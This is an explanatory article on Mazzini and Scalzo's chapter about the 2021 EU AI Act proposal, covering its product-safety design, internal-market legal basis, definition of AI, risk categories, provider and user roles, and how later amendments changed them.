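# Mazzini and Scalzo on the Key Concepts of the AI Act Proposal

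## The chapter, its authors and the 2021 proposal

"The Proposal for the Artificial Intelligence Act: Considerations around Some Key Concepts" is a book chapter by Gabriele Mazzini and Salvatore Scalzo, two officials of the European Commission, the body that drafts EU laws. It is about the AI law that the Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 (COM(2021) 206 final, "the proposal"). Mazzini led the drafting, and Scalzo worked on the same law in the Commission's AI unit. Over the next three years the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, reworked much of the text. The result, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 ("the adopted Act"), came into force in August 2024, and the two institutions amended it in 2026.

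A drafter's explanation interests lawyers because legislation includes little of the reasoning behind it. The recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, give a rule's purpose but seldom explain why the drafters chose one term over another. Early readers of the proposal wanted more explanation. *A proposal for AI Change*, an overview in the Luiss Law Review, listed the scope, the definition of AI systems and the risk-based approach among the points that might need clarification. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) aimed to help people with useful expertise who might find the text arcane. Mazzini and Scalzo could answer such questions as insiders, but they could explain only the Commission's choices. Parliament and the Council had to approve an identical text. Mazzini and Bagni (2023) point out in *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the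 financial sector* that the Commission gives technical support in the final negotiations but has no vote.

### Publication and authors

The chapter is available as a preprint on SSRN, an online repository for papers in law and the social sciences. Mazzini and Bagni date it 2023, but the preprint is probably older. SSRN numbers papers in order of submission, and the chapter's number falls about seven tenths of the way between those of a 2019 paper by Mazzini and a 2023 paper by other authors, which suggests it was submitted in 2022.

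The book is most likely the proceedings of "La via europea per l'intelligenza artificiale" ("The European way for artificial intelligence"), a conference at Ca' Foscari University in Venice on 25 and 26 November 2021. Finocchiaro (2022), who spoke there, noted that the university's Department of Economics was going to publish the papers. A conference in 2021, a preprint in 2022 and a printed volume after that would explain why scholars' footnotes give different years. The Council settled its position on the proposal in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, so if the chapter was written before then, it explains the Commission's draft without either institution's changes.

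Mazzini joined the Commission in August 2017, after posts at the EU Court of Justice and in Parliament's legal service and eight years in the United States. He was team leader for the AI Act at DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. Biographies differ slightly on his part in the drafting. The European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini*, a speaker biography, says he "designed and co-drafted" the proposal. CERRE's *Gabriele Mazzini*, a profile from a Brussels think tank, calls him its "architect and lead author". The OECD's *Gabriele Mazzini*, written after he had moved to a research post at MIT, says he "designed and led the drafting" and was the principal adviser during the negotiations. Such biographies tend to be flattering, and many people work on a Commission proposal before the commissioners adopt it, but all three describe his role as central.

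Scalzo was a policy and legal officer in DG CNECT's unit for AI policy development and coordination, according to the OECD's *Salvatore Scalzo*. He had earlier spent six years in the Commission's medical devices unit, where he worked on medical software and the negotiation of the new medical device regulations, according to BSC Brussels' *Salvatore Scalzo*. Medical device regulation was one of the models for the AI proposal, so Scalzo knew that model from his own work. He and Mazzini also co-wrote, with nine others, *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues, 2023), a paper for a computer science conference on fairness and accountability.

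### From the White Paper to the proposal

The Commission's work on AI policy began with a communication in April 2018. That year the Commission also appointed a High-Level Expert Group, which published voluntary ethics guidelines in 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency. Also in 2019, Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for Commission president, promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* traces the proposal back to that promise.

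In February 2020 the Commission published its White Paper on AI, a consultation document that Mazzini co-wrote. It suggested binding requirements for high-risk applications only, and some 1,200 companies, organisations and individuals responded. In October 2020 Parliament passed resolutions on AI ethics, liability and intellectual property. The proposal followed six months later. The White Paper's two themes were "excellence" and "trust". Nine days after the proposal came out, Sioli and Viola (2021), DG CNECT's director for AI and its director-general, called these themes the two pillars of the regulation in *European Commission: "Here lies the true strength of our AI Regulation"*.

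The proposal keeps much of the expert group's ethics guidelines and turns several of their voluntary requirements into legal conditions for selling a high-risk system.

The proposal has 85 articles in twelve titles, with nine annexes. Title I sets out its scope and definitions. Title II bans a handful of practices. Title III, by far the longest, deals with high-risk AI systems, which must meet detailed requirements before companies may put them on the market. Title IV requires disclosure, for example that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot. Title V provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new systems under an authority's supervision. Titles VI to VIII create a European AI Board, a public database of high-risk systems and rules for monitoring systems after sale. Title IX encourages voluntary codes of conduct for low-risk systems, and Title X sets fines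 of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Titles XI and XII are technical.

### How EU product safety law works

Title III is hard to understand without knowing how the EU regulates products such as toys, lifts and machinery. Mazzini and Bagni write that the Commission designed the proposal to follow the logic of the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common rules for product safety law. The framework dates from 2008, but its basic idea is from 1985. Before then, EU product laws included technical details, and ministers could spend years agreeing on a single product. The 1985 reform kept only the goals in the law and moved the details elsewhere.

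A software company might want to sell lenders a system that scores individuals' creditworthiness, a use the proposal classes as high-risk.

1. **The law states essential requirements.** These describe a result and leave the method open. Mazzini and Bagni list them for high-risk AI: data quality and governance, documentation and traceability, transparency and the provision of information, human oversight, and robustness, cybersecurity and accuracy. The credit-scoring system must therefore reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The proposal contains no figure.

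2. **Standards supply the detail.** The Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations, to write technical standards for the requirements. Once the Commission has published the reference of such a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it enjoys a presumption of compliance with the requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary. The company may use some other method, but then it has to show for itself that the method is good enough. Where standards are missing or inadequate, the proposal lets the Commission write "common specifications" in their place.

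3. **The maker assesses conformity.** The company compiles technical documentation, sets up a quality management system and checks its product against the requirements. For some products an outside body, known as a notified body, has to do the checking. Under the proposal a credit-scoring company does it alone, as do the providers of most other stand-alone high-risk systems. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the provider needs an outside body unless it has applied harmonised standards in full. If the AI is a safety component of a product that already needs an assessment, such as a medical device, the check on the AI forms part of that assessment.

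4. **The maker signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark.** With the declaration the company takes legal responsibility for compliance. The mark then opens the whole EU market, since no member state may keep the product out on grounds that the law already covers. A substantial change to the system means a new assessment.

5. **Authorities police the market.** Each member state designates authorities that can demand documents, investigate, order corrections and impose penalties. In the proposal this step relies on Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on market surveillance.

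No official examines the credit-scoring system before the first lender buys it. This is normal under EU product law, but it surprises people who expect something like the licensing of medicines.

### Why the drafters chose this model

In the explanatory memorandum, its commentary at the front of the proposal, the Commission compares a voluntary labelling scheme, separate laws for each sector, a single law for high-risk uses (with or without codes of conduct for the rest) and binding rules for all AI. It chose the single law with codes of conduct. Mazzini and Bagni explain that, to be proportionate, a horizontal law (one that applies across sectors) should regulate AI only where the risk makes it strictly necessary and should burden companies as little as possible. They justify the product safety technique mainly by the EU's many years of experience with it, including for products that already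 contained AI, such as medical devices.

A manufacturer of AI-driven surgical equipment already had a conformity procedure, an outside body and a supervising authority. Because the AI rules were written in the same form, the drafters could add them to the existing procedure instead of requiring a second one.

The argument is weaker for systems like credit scoring, where the main worry is discrimination or exclusion rather than physical injury. An engineer can test whether a lift cable holds a given load, but whether a scoring model treats applicants fairly depends partly on contested judgements about what fairness is. Under the regulatory model, standards committees and the companies themselves make many of those judgements. In *Regulating AI and the key-role of standard in the co-regulation of ICT*, Monica examines the legal limits of using standards in this way. *Considering Fundamental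 Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls for everyone with a stake in AI to take part directly in writing standards, since future standards will otherwise lack legitimacy. *The European Union's AI Act*, a Cambridge University Press chapter on the law's later form, is more critical, finding that key provisions leave critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers "without adequate oversight".

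The memorandum contains a partial reply. Hardly anyone had experience in auditing AI in 2021, so the Commission considered internal checks combined with strong enforcement afterwards a reasonable start. That is a fair point, since compulsory outside audits would have left companies waiting for very few auditors. But the defence holds only if authorities have the staff and skill to find faults after sale, and if standards exist by the time companies need them. It also does not answer the objection about who decides what counts as fair.

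### The internal market as legal basis

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they contain no general power to protect fundamental rights. The drafters relied mainly on one of these treaties, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Its Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. Article 114 is also the usual basis for product safety law, so the legal basis and the choice of product safety law as a model supported each other. The drafters added Article 16, on data protection, for the rules on police use of remote biometric identification.

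The case for Article 114 appears in the proposal's second recital. Some member states were considering their own AI rules, and differing national rules would split the market and impose several sets of duties on a company selling the same system in several countries. In its comments on the draft, the University of Aberdeen identified this as the market integration logic behind most EU law, which replaces divergent national rules with uniform ones. It observed that the reasons for the proposal, at least as worded, seem to revolve around the market. The proposal also had other aims. Casonato and Marchetti, in *Prime osservazioni sulla proposta di regolamento dell'Unione europea*, describe an attempt to protect European rights and values without holding back the technology or the industry. Inglese (2024) asks in the title of *Il regolamento sull'intelligenza artificiale come atto per il completamento*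 whether the regulation really serves the completion and good functioning of the internal market.

In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising because a law under Article 114 must genuinely improve the conditions for the internal market, and differences between national rules are not enough to justify one. The Court also accepts laws that prevent future obstacles to trade, as long as those obstacles are likely. A law that passes this test may pursue other goals as well, and Article 114 itself requires the Commission to aim for a high level of health, safety and consumer protection. The proposal looks fairly safe under this test. Few national AI laws existed in 2021, but it was reasonable to expect them. The rules on high-risk systems, with their CE mark and guaranteed market access, fit the test best. The bans in Title II fit it less well because banning a practice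 does not open a market for it, so they have to be defended on the ground that a common list prevents differing national bans.

The choice limits national parliaments. The Aberdeen comments use the term "maximum harmonisation", which means that where an EU law of this kind settles a matter, member states can no longer set stricter rules on it. How much power they lose depends on the law's scope, and so on how it defines an AI system.

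## What counts as AI and which uses are high-risk

### The definition of 2021

Article 3(1) of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) requires an AI system to be software developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I. The system must also be able to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that serve objectives set by humans and influence its surroundings.

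Annex I has three entries. The first is machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples. The second is logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which people write expert knowledge into the program. Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, gives the example of MYCIN, a 1972 system that made diagnoses from blood tests using rules from doctors. The third covers statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of revising probabilities as data come in), and search and optimisation methods.

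In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission states two aims for this definition: it should be as technology-neutral and durable as possible, and it should give companies legal certainty. The article's general wording serves the first aim. The list serves the second, and Article 4 would have let the Commission update it as similar techniques appeared. Most respondents to the Commission's consultation had wanted a narrow, precise definition instead. Most had also wanted regulation to follow risk, and the proposal does this by attaching the heavy duties only to high-risk uses. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a policy brief, describes the result as a hybrid of a broad definition and defined use cases.

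Critics objected that the definition covered ordinary software. Statistics, search and optimisation are used throughout computing, so a route planner or a spreadsheet that fits a trend line could count as AI. Trincado Castán reports that companies and trade groups, including Intel, IBM and DigitalEurope, raised this objection in their comments to the Commission, and that, according to one early assessment, virtually any computer program would fall within the law.

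The drafters' reply rests on the structure of the proposal, under which counting as AI creates almost no duties by itself. The spreadsheet's owner has no new duties unless the spreadsheet serves a use that the proposal bans, lists as high-risk or subjects to disclosure requirements. The Commission estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Other estimates that Trincado Castán collected range from about €5,000 to €400,000, and their precision is disputed.

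The reply works for the spreadsheet but less well for a simple points formula that an authority uses to decide who gets a benefit, because there the definition does determine whether the heavy duties apply. Some scholars think the definition should cover such formulas, since a rejected claimant is no better off because the formula was simple, and a few of these scholars proposed calling the law a "Software Act". The drafters' own reasoning helps their case. If the danger lies in the use, a list of techniques is hard to justify except as a way of keeping the law recognisably about AI.

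Trincado Castán also warns that other laws may borrow the definition. The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive, since withdrawn, did so. Whether the definition is harmless in another law depends on how well that law's own provisions limit its effect.

### The adopted wording and the 2025 guidelines

Parliament and the Council both deleted Annex I. The Council's position of late 2022 named machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in its definition and left out the statistical methods. This narrowed the definition less than it seemed to, because the recitals brought back Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation as examples of the two remaining approaches. Parliament's definition of June 2023 named no techniques and was close to the 2019 definition of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles many governments follow. Parliament chose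 this wording even though a draft opinion from its legal affairs committee had favoured a definition built around machine learning.

The adopted Act follows the OECD's revised text of November 2023. An AI system is now a "machine-based system" that can work with some autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" for explicit or implicit objectives. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a system that never changes after deployment still counts.

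Inference is supposed to separate AI from other software. A recital in the negotiators' draft of 21 January 2024, which the law firm Schoenherr circulated as *AI-Act Draft* (2024), already explained this. It excludes systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons", and recital 12 of the adopted Act keeps the exclusion. But recital 12 also counts drawing conclusions from encoded knowledge as inference. People wrote all the rules of the expert system MYCIN, so it is not obvious whether such a program counts as AI. Shortly before February 2025, a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq still warned that the definition might cover hand-built expert systems.

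The Commission published guidelines on the definition that month. They treat an expert system for medical diagnosis as AI, because it reasons from stored knowledge to a conclusion about a new patient. They place four kinds of software outside the definition:

- tools that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods;
- basic data processing, such as spreadsheets, databases and sales dashboards;
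- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a formula written by its programmers;
- simple predictions, such as a forecast that just repeats the historical average.

This concedes much of the original objection, four years later. It also means a lender could try to argue that its credit scoring falls outside the Act. The passage on optimisation mentions linear and logistic regression, and lenders have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, which is a high-risk use. The argument is probably wrong, since a credit score evaluates a person and does not merely speed up a calculation, but the guidelines do not rule it out. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

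### Banned, high-risk, disclosed and free

Once software counts as an AI system, the rules that apply to it depend on what it is for. The memorandum distinguishes three levels of risk: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. Many commentators instead draw a four-level pyramid, in which systems with transparency duties have their own level.

Article 5 of the proposal bans four practices. The first two are manipulation through subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The drafters left other manipulation of adults to data protection, consumer and digital services law. The third is social scoring by public authorities, when the score leads to someone being treated badly in an unrelated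 setting or out of proportion to what they did.

The last ban covers live remote biometric identification by police in public places, and it has large exceptions. Police may use it to search for victims of crime, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or look for suspects in serious offences. They can do so only if the member state has chosen to allow it in its own law, and a judge or independent authority normally has to approve each use first.

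The adopted Act prohibits more practices than the proposal. For instance, it extends the ban on social scoring to private companies and bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls the set of forbidden practices "ill-defined".

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can become high-risk. The first is based on existing product safety law, which covers products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI must be a safety component of a regulated product, or be such a product itself, and the product must need a check by an outside body before sale. If the law allows a toy's manufacturer to do the check alone, AI inside that toy is not high-risk by this route. "High-risk" also has a different meaning here than in the product's own law. Medium-risk medical devices also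 need an outside check, so the AI in them can be high-risk even when the device is not.

The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

1. biometric identification and categorisation;
2. critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity;
3. education and vocational training;
4. employment and the management of workers;
5. essential private and public services, including credit and welfare benefits;
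6. law enforcement;
7. migration, asylum and border control;
8. justice and democratic processes.

The areas are only headings, and a system is high-risk if it serves one of the particular uses listed under them. For example, the list includes programs that help judges research and apply the law, but not programs that remove names from judgments. Under Article 7 the Commission may add uses within the eight areas, but it may not add new areas. Any added use must be at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission has to consider, among other things, how many people a system could harm, whether they can opt out, how far they depend on the result and how easily it can be reversed.

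Article 52 addresses deception. It requires that people be told when they are dealing with a machine, when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them into categories by their biometric data, and when a realistic image, recording or video is artificial. There are exceptions, including for law enforcement. The pyramid is misleading here because these duties can apply in addition to the others. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants must disclose that it is a chatbot and also meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

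For everything else, such as spam filters and most video games, the proposal provides only for voluntary codes of conduct. Other laws, including data protection and consumer law, still apply to these systems.

### Why the purpose decides

The drafters took the idea of classifying by intended purpose from product safety law. In the memorandum, the European Commission explains that classification depends on a system's specific purpose and manner of use as well as the function it performs. Under Article 3(12) of the proposal, the intended purpose is the one the provider states in its instructions for use, technical documentation, and advertising and sales material. Excluding a use in the manual therefore does little to help a company whose brochures recommend the product for that use.

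Suppose a developer has trained a program to rank short texts by importance. A retailer buys a version that sorts customers' emails, so that complaints about missing parcels reach staff before questions about opening hours. A recruitment company buys a version with the same underlying code that puts the most promising job applications at the top.

Both versions are AI systems under the 2021 definition and the adopted one, since both use machine learning and produce a ranking that influences what staff do next. Neither involves a banned practice or is a safety component of a product. Only the second version, which screens job applications, is high-risk, because the employment entry in Annex III covers recruitment and selection and expressly includes screening or filtering applications. Annex III does not list the first version's use, sorting customer emails for a shop.

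The two programs use the same technique but differ in the harm they could do. A mistake by the retailer's program makes a customer wait longer for an answer, while a mistake by the recruiter's program may mean that an applicant loses a job without finding out why. A program that has learned from past hiring decisions may also repeat the same mistake against women or older people in thousands of cases. The drafters give this risk of perpetuating past discrimination as a reason for listing employment. If an ambulance service used the email version to decide which calls to answer first, that use would also be high-risk, because Annex III includes the dispatch of emergency services.

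Testers also need to know a system's use to check whether it is accurate enough and whether its training data suit the people and setting concerned. If they know that a text-ranking program will be used in recruitment, for example, they can check whether equally qualified applicants from different groups receive similar rankings.

### Do fixed fields of use track the risk?

A list of uses is easy to apply but crude. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2023) argue in *Taking AI Risks Seriously* that the Act's risk categories are tied statically to broad fields of application, which may lead to misjudging how large a risk is. They would apply the categories to specific scenarios instead. They borrow their model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which treats risk as the result of interactions between the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how people respond.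 On this view, a recruitment tool with careful human review and few applicants may pose less risk than an unlisted system that reaches millions.

Their diagnosis is right, since two systems under the same entry in Annex III can differ enormously. But their remedy would require a company to estimate exposure and vulnerability for each scenario before it knew which rules applied, and competitors could reach different answers about similar products. The drafters gave up some accuracy so that companies could look up their duties in advance.

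Parliament and the Council partly addressed the critics' objections. Under Article 6(3) of the adopted Act, a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task; it improves the result of work a human has already completed; it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review; or it does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it before sale.

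The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, so such a system is always high-risk. Profiling, a term from data protection law, means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work or reliability. The recruiter's ranking program profiles applicants, so it stays high-risk even if a human reads every application afterwards. A program that only finds duplicate applications is probably exempt. A program that pulls each applicant's qualifications into a table is harder to classify. It looks preparatory, but if it also marks who meets the requirements, it has begun to evaluate people.

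Article 6(3) exempts harmless systems whose use is listed, but dangerous systems missing from the list stay off it until someone amends Annex III. It also makes the law harder to apply. In 2025, Bertolini, Fedorczyk and colleagues compared classification under Article 6 to the riddle of the Sphinx, with the legislator as the monster and the developer of a complex system as the traveller who has to answer. Under the 2021 proposal, a company with a stand-alone system mainly had to find out whether its use was on the list. Now it also has to judge whether the system materially influences decisions, whether it fits one of the four descriptions and whether it profiles anyone. A wrong answer can lead to needless compliance costs or a fine.

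The legislators expected the difficulty and told the Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples by February 2026. The Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation only after that date. By then, some of the certainty the drafters had gained by using a fixed list was lost.

### Systems without a purpose

General-purpose AI is a more basic problem for the drafters' approach. A large language model can draft emails, write computer code and rank job applications, and its developer may not have intended any of these uses in particular. If systems are classified by their intended purpose, a model without a specific one cannot be classified. *The AI Act*, an overview of the finished law, notes that the Commission did not consider such systems in its draft of April 2021.

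Within months, the Council of the European Union took up the problem in its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), a compromise text of 29 November. The text would have kept the drafters' principle. Putting a general-purpose system on the market would not in itself have brought it under the regulation, and whoever then gave it a regulated purpose would have counted as its provider. The text is dated three days after the Venice conference, so if Mazzini and Scalzo finished their chapter in 2022, the question was already under negotiation.

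That solution is consistent, but it puts the burden on the wrong company. A small recruitment firm that builds on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or correct a bias in the model itself. By December 2022 the Council had changed its position and wanted to apply adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that others might put to high-risk uses. ChatGPT had appeared a few days earlier. Parliament's position of June 2023 included separate duties for developers of "foundation models", its term for large models that others can adapt to many tasks.

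The adopted Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. All developers of these models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. They must also draw up technical documentation and give companies that build on the model the information they need, though developers of most open-source models are exempt from these two duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including evaluating the models, reducing systemic risks, reporting incidents and ensuring cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

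This departs clearly from the 2021 design, because the amount of computation used to train a model does not show what anyone will use it for. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* welcomes the chapter as a shift from reactive to proactive governance but doubts whether authorities can enforce it and whether it will last. The new rules also depend on a distinction between a model and the system built around it, although the Act never defines "AI model" in general. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes a framework for drawing that boundary.

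Whether a system is high-risk still depends on its intended purpose. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a language model has a high-risk system, as it would have under the proposal. Classification is more difficult when a manager pastes fifty applications into a general chat assistant and asks for the best five. The model's developer may have met every duty in the new chapter, but none of those duties is specific to hiring. If the assistant's provider has never mentioned recruitment, its documents do not make the assistant a recruitment system. But the manager is using it as one, which raises the question of whether the manager's employer has changed the assistant's purpose and so taken on the duties of a provider.

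## Providers, users and the fit with other EU law

### Two roles

Article 3 of the proposal defines "provider" and "user", and whether an employer takes on a provider's duties depends first on these definitions. A provider is any person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to market it or put it into service under its own name or trademark. This applies even if the system is free. A user is any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own lending is both a provider and a user.

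In the text-ranking example, the developer is the provider and the retailer that sorts its customers' emails is a user. The customers are neither, and nor are the job applicants in the other version of the example. The adopted Act makes this clearer by calling the user a "deployer". *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor in the adopted Act's definitions, including importers and distributors, but providers and deployers still have most of the duties.

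The drafters put the heaviest duties on the provider because product safety law puts them on the manufacturer. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, traces the reasoning to a 2008 EU decision, under which the manufacturer is best placed to assess the product because it knows the design and production process in detail. Much of this holds for AI, since by the time an employer buys a recruitment tool, someone else has chosen the training data, the goal and the tests. Under the proposal's recitals, one identifiable body should also take responsibility, whether or not it designed the system. This gives authorities one company to pursue instead of thousands of customers.

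A program that ranks job applicants may suit one employer but fail for another with different applicants, whereas a lift works much the same in any building. Article 29 therefore gives users of high-risk systems some duties too. They must follow the provider's instructions, ensure that any input data they control are relevant, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control. After a serious incident, they must stop using the system and tell the provider.

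Article 29 contains no separate duty of human oversight. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that a provider willing to take regulatory risk could write instructions that demand little supervision, and a user who followed them would not be liable. A stricter leaked draft from January 2021 required providers to specify organisational measures, for example to let supervisors reject the system's output without fearing for their jobs, and required users to follow those measures. The published proposal left these measures to the user's discretion.

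Parliament and the Council moved back towards the leaked draft. Article 26 of the adopted Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them.

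### When a user becomes a provider

Under Article 28 of the proposal, a user, importer, distributor or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- markets a high-risk system, or puts one into service, under its own name or trademark;
- changes the intended purpose of a high-risk system already on the market or in service;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system.

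An employer might buy the email sorter, use it to rank job applications and interview the applicants it ranks highest. The risk to applicants is at least as great as with the recruitment version, since nobody has tested this program on applications. But Article 28 seems not to cover the employer, because its rules on changes of purpose and substantial modifications apply only to systems that are already high-risk, and the email sorter was not.

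Annex III goes by the provider's intended purpose, so the employer's intention to use the sorter for recruitment counts only if the employer is already the provider. It is therefore circular to argue that this use makes the sorter high-risk and that the employer becomes the provider by putting a high-risk system into service under its own name. An employer that commissioned a recruitment version would be the provider because it had a system developed, which is different from buying a standard product and using it for something else. A court might have stretched Article 28 to fit the law's aims, but it would probably have hesitated to uphold a large fine on that basis.

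On a literal reading, nobody has the high-risk duties, because the developer never intended the sorter for recruitment and Article 29 applies only to users of systems that are already high-risk. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw related problems elsewhere in the proposal. Vendors could try to avoid the ban on manipulative systems by selling general-purpose ones for customers to reconfigure. They thought the distinction between provider and user could disappear with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and suggested that the law might recognise hybrid roles.

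Article 25 of the adopted Act closes the gap. A deployer now becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk. This covers the employer with the email sorter. The rule expressly includes general-purpose AI systems, so it can also apply when a manager asks a chat assistant to pick the best five of fifty applications. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text with the latest changes marked.

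Regular use for a new purpose is presumably enough for the new rule to apply. Some doubt remains, because if the provider's documents fix the intended purpose, a customer cannot strictly change it, but on that reading the rule would hardly ever apply. A single manager acting against company policy is a harder case, since the employer may not be using the assistant "under its authority". The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25, which could settle this.

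An employer that becomes a provider has to manage risks, write technical documentation and assess the conformity of a program it did not build, so it needs the developer's help. Article 25 obliges the original provider to cooperate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies that this includes providing adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A developer that refuses can now be fined.

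The duty does not apply, however, if the developer has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the email sorter's terms may be enough. That is fair to a small developer that never wanted to sell recruitment software. The employer would probably be unable to document the program properly and would have to buy one made for recruitment.

### An addition to existing law

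The drafters expected these duties to protect people alongside other laws. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), describes the proposal as complementing data protection and equality law, which apply to the employer whether it is a user, a provider or neither. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the employer needs a lawful basis for processing the applications and must tell applicants what it does with their data. The GDPR also restricts significant decisions made by automated means alone. Equality law prohibits discriminatory hiring whether or not the employer uses software.

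These laws reduced the harm from the gap in Article 28 but did not fill it. None of them requires the technical file, tests and declaration of conformity that a provider must complete under Title III. Without these records, a rejected applicant may find it very hard to show how the program treated different groups. The drafters' case for an additional law is strongest here, because the proposal would produce evidence needed to enforce the older laws.

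The proposal overlaps with data protection law more than the word "complement" suggests. Under recital 41, the regulation does not provide a legal ground for processing personal data. But Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and Article 54 lets developers in regulatory sandboxes reuse personal data collected for another purpose. In the University of Aberdeen's response, *Commentary to the Commission's proposal for the "AI Act"*, Cserne, Ducato and Živković asked how Article 54 could be reconciled with recital 41.

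Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that providers could not use the exemption for bias detection if their system was not high-risk, even though such systems can also discriminate. The Digital Omnibus extends the exemption to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

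The drafters left compensation to separate laws. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that injured people might be able to rely on the user's duties when suing under national law. The Commission's proposed directive on AI liability failed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software marketed after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. So someone who loses a job opportunity because of a biased program has to rely on equality law, data protection law or national rules on damages.

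### Two groups of product laws

For AI inside physical products, how the proposal relates to other law depends on which section of Annex II lists the product's own law. The proposal applies together with the laws in Section A, which follow the New Legislative Framework and include those on lifts, toys and medical devices. If a lift contains an AI safety component, the AI requirements cover the risks specific to AI, and the lift law covers the safety of the whole lift.

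Section B lists laws on cars, aircraft, trains, ships' equipment and farm vehicles, among others. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, these belong to an older style of product regulation, with more technical detail in the law and a stronger role for public bodies. In the Commission text that the Council of the EU circulated for comments in autumn 2021, "only Article 84", on evaluating and reviewing the regulation, applies to high-risk AI in these products. The proposal's final title instead amends the older laws so that the Commission must take the AI requirements into account when it next writes detailed rules under them.

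An AI braking system in a car can therefore be high-risk without having to meet the requirements in Title III. This respects the expertise of car and aviation regulators, but the protection applies only once the Commission updates each sector's rules. The phrase "taking into account" also leaves the Commission some freedom over what those rules contain. The adopted Act keeps the two groups and renumbers the annex as Annex I.

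### Can member states be stricter?

Although the proposal adds to other EU law, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that it could displace national law. Nearly all its duties concern high-risk systems, but its scope covers AI systems in general. Since the reach of maximum harmonisation depends on that scope, the proposal could prevent national rules for a huge range of software on which it imposes no requirements itself. They write that ordinary product safety laws do not typically harmonise areas they leave unregulated.

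Mazzini and Scalzo consider the marketing of AI fully harmonised. For example, a member state could limit the carbon footprint of AI systems sold on its territory only under one of the narrow exceptions in Article 114 TFEU and with the Commission's approval.

It is less clear whether states can keep national rules on use, partly because earlier laws of this type put no duties on users after installation. The Court of Justice upheld a tobacco directive by finding that it harmonised only some aspects of packaging, but that directive's text referred to "certain aspects", and the AI proposal has no such wording. Article 29 does preserve national duties for users of high-risk systems, so states might, strangely, have more freedom to regulate the use of dangerous systems than of harmless ones. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were unsure whether France could keep its transparency rules for public-sector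 algorithms where these went beyond high-risk systems.

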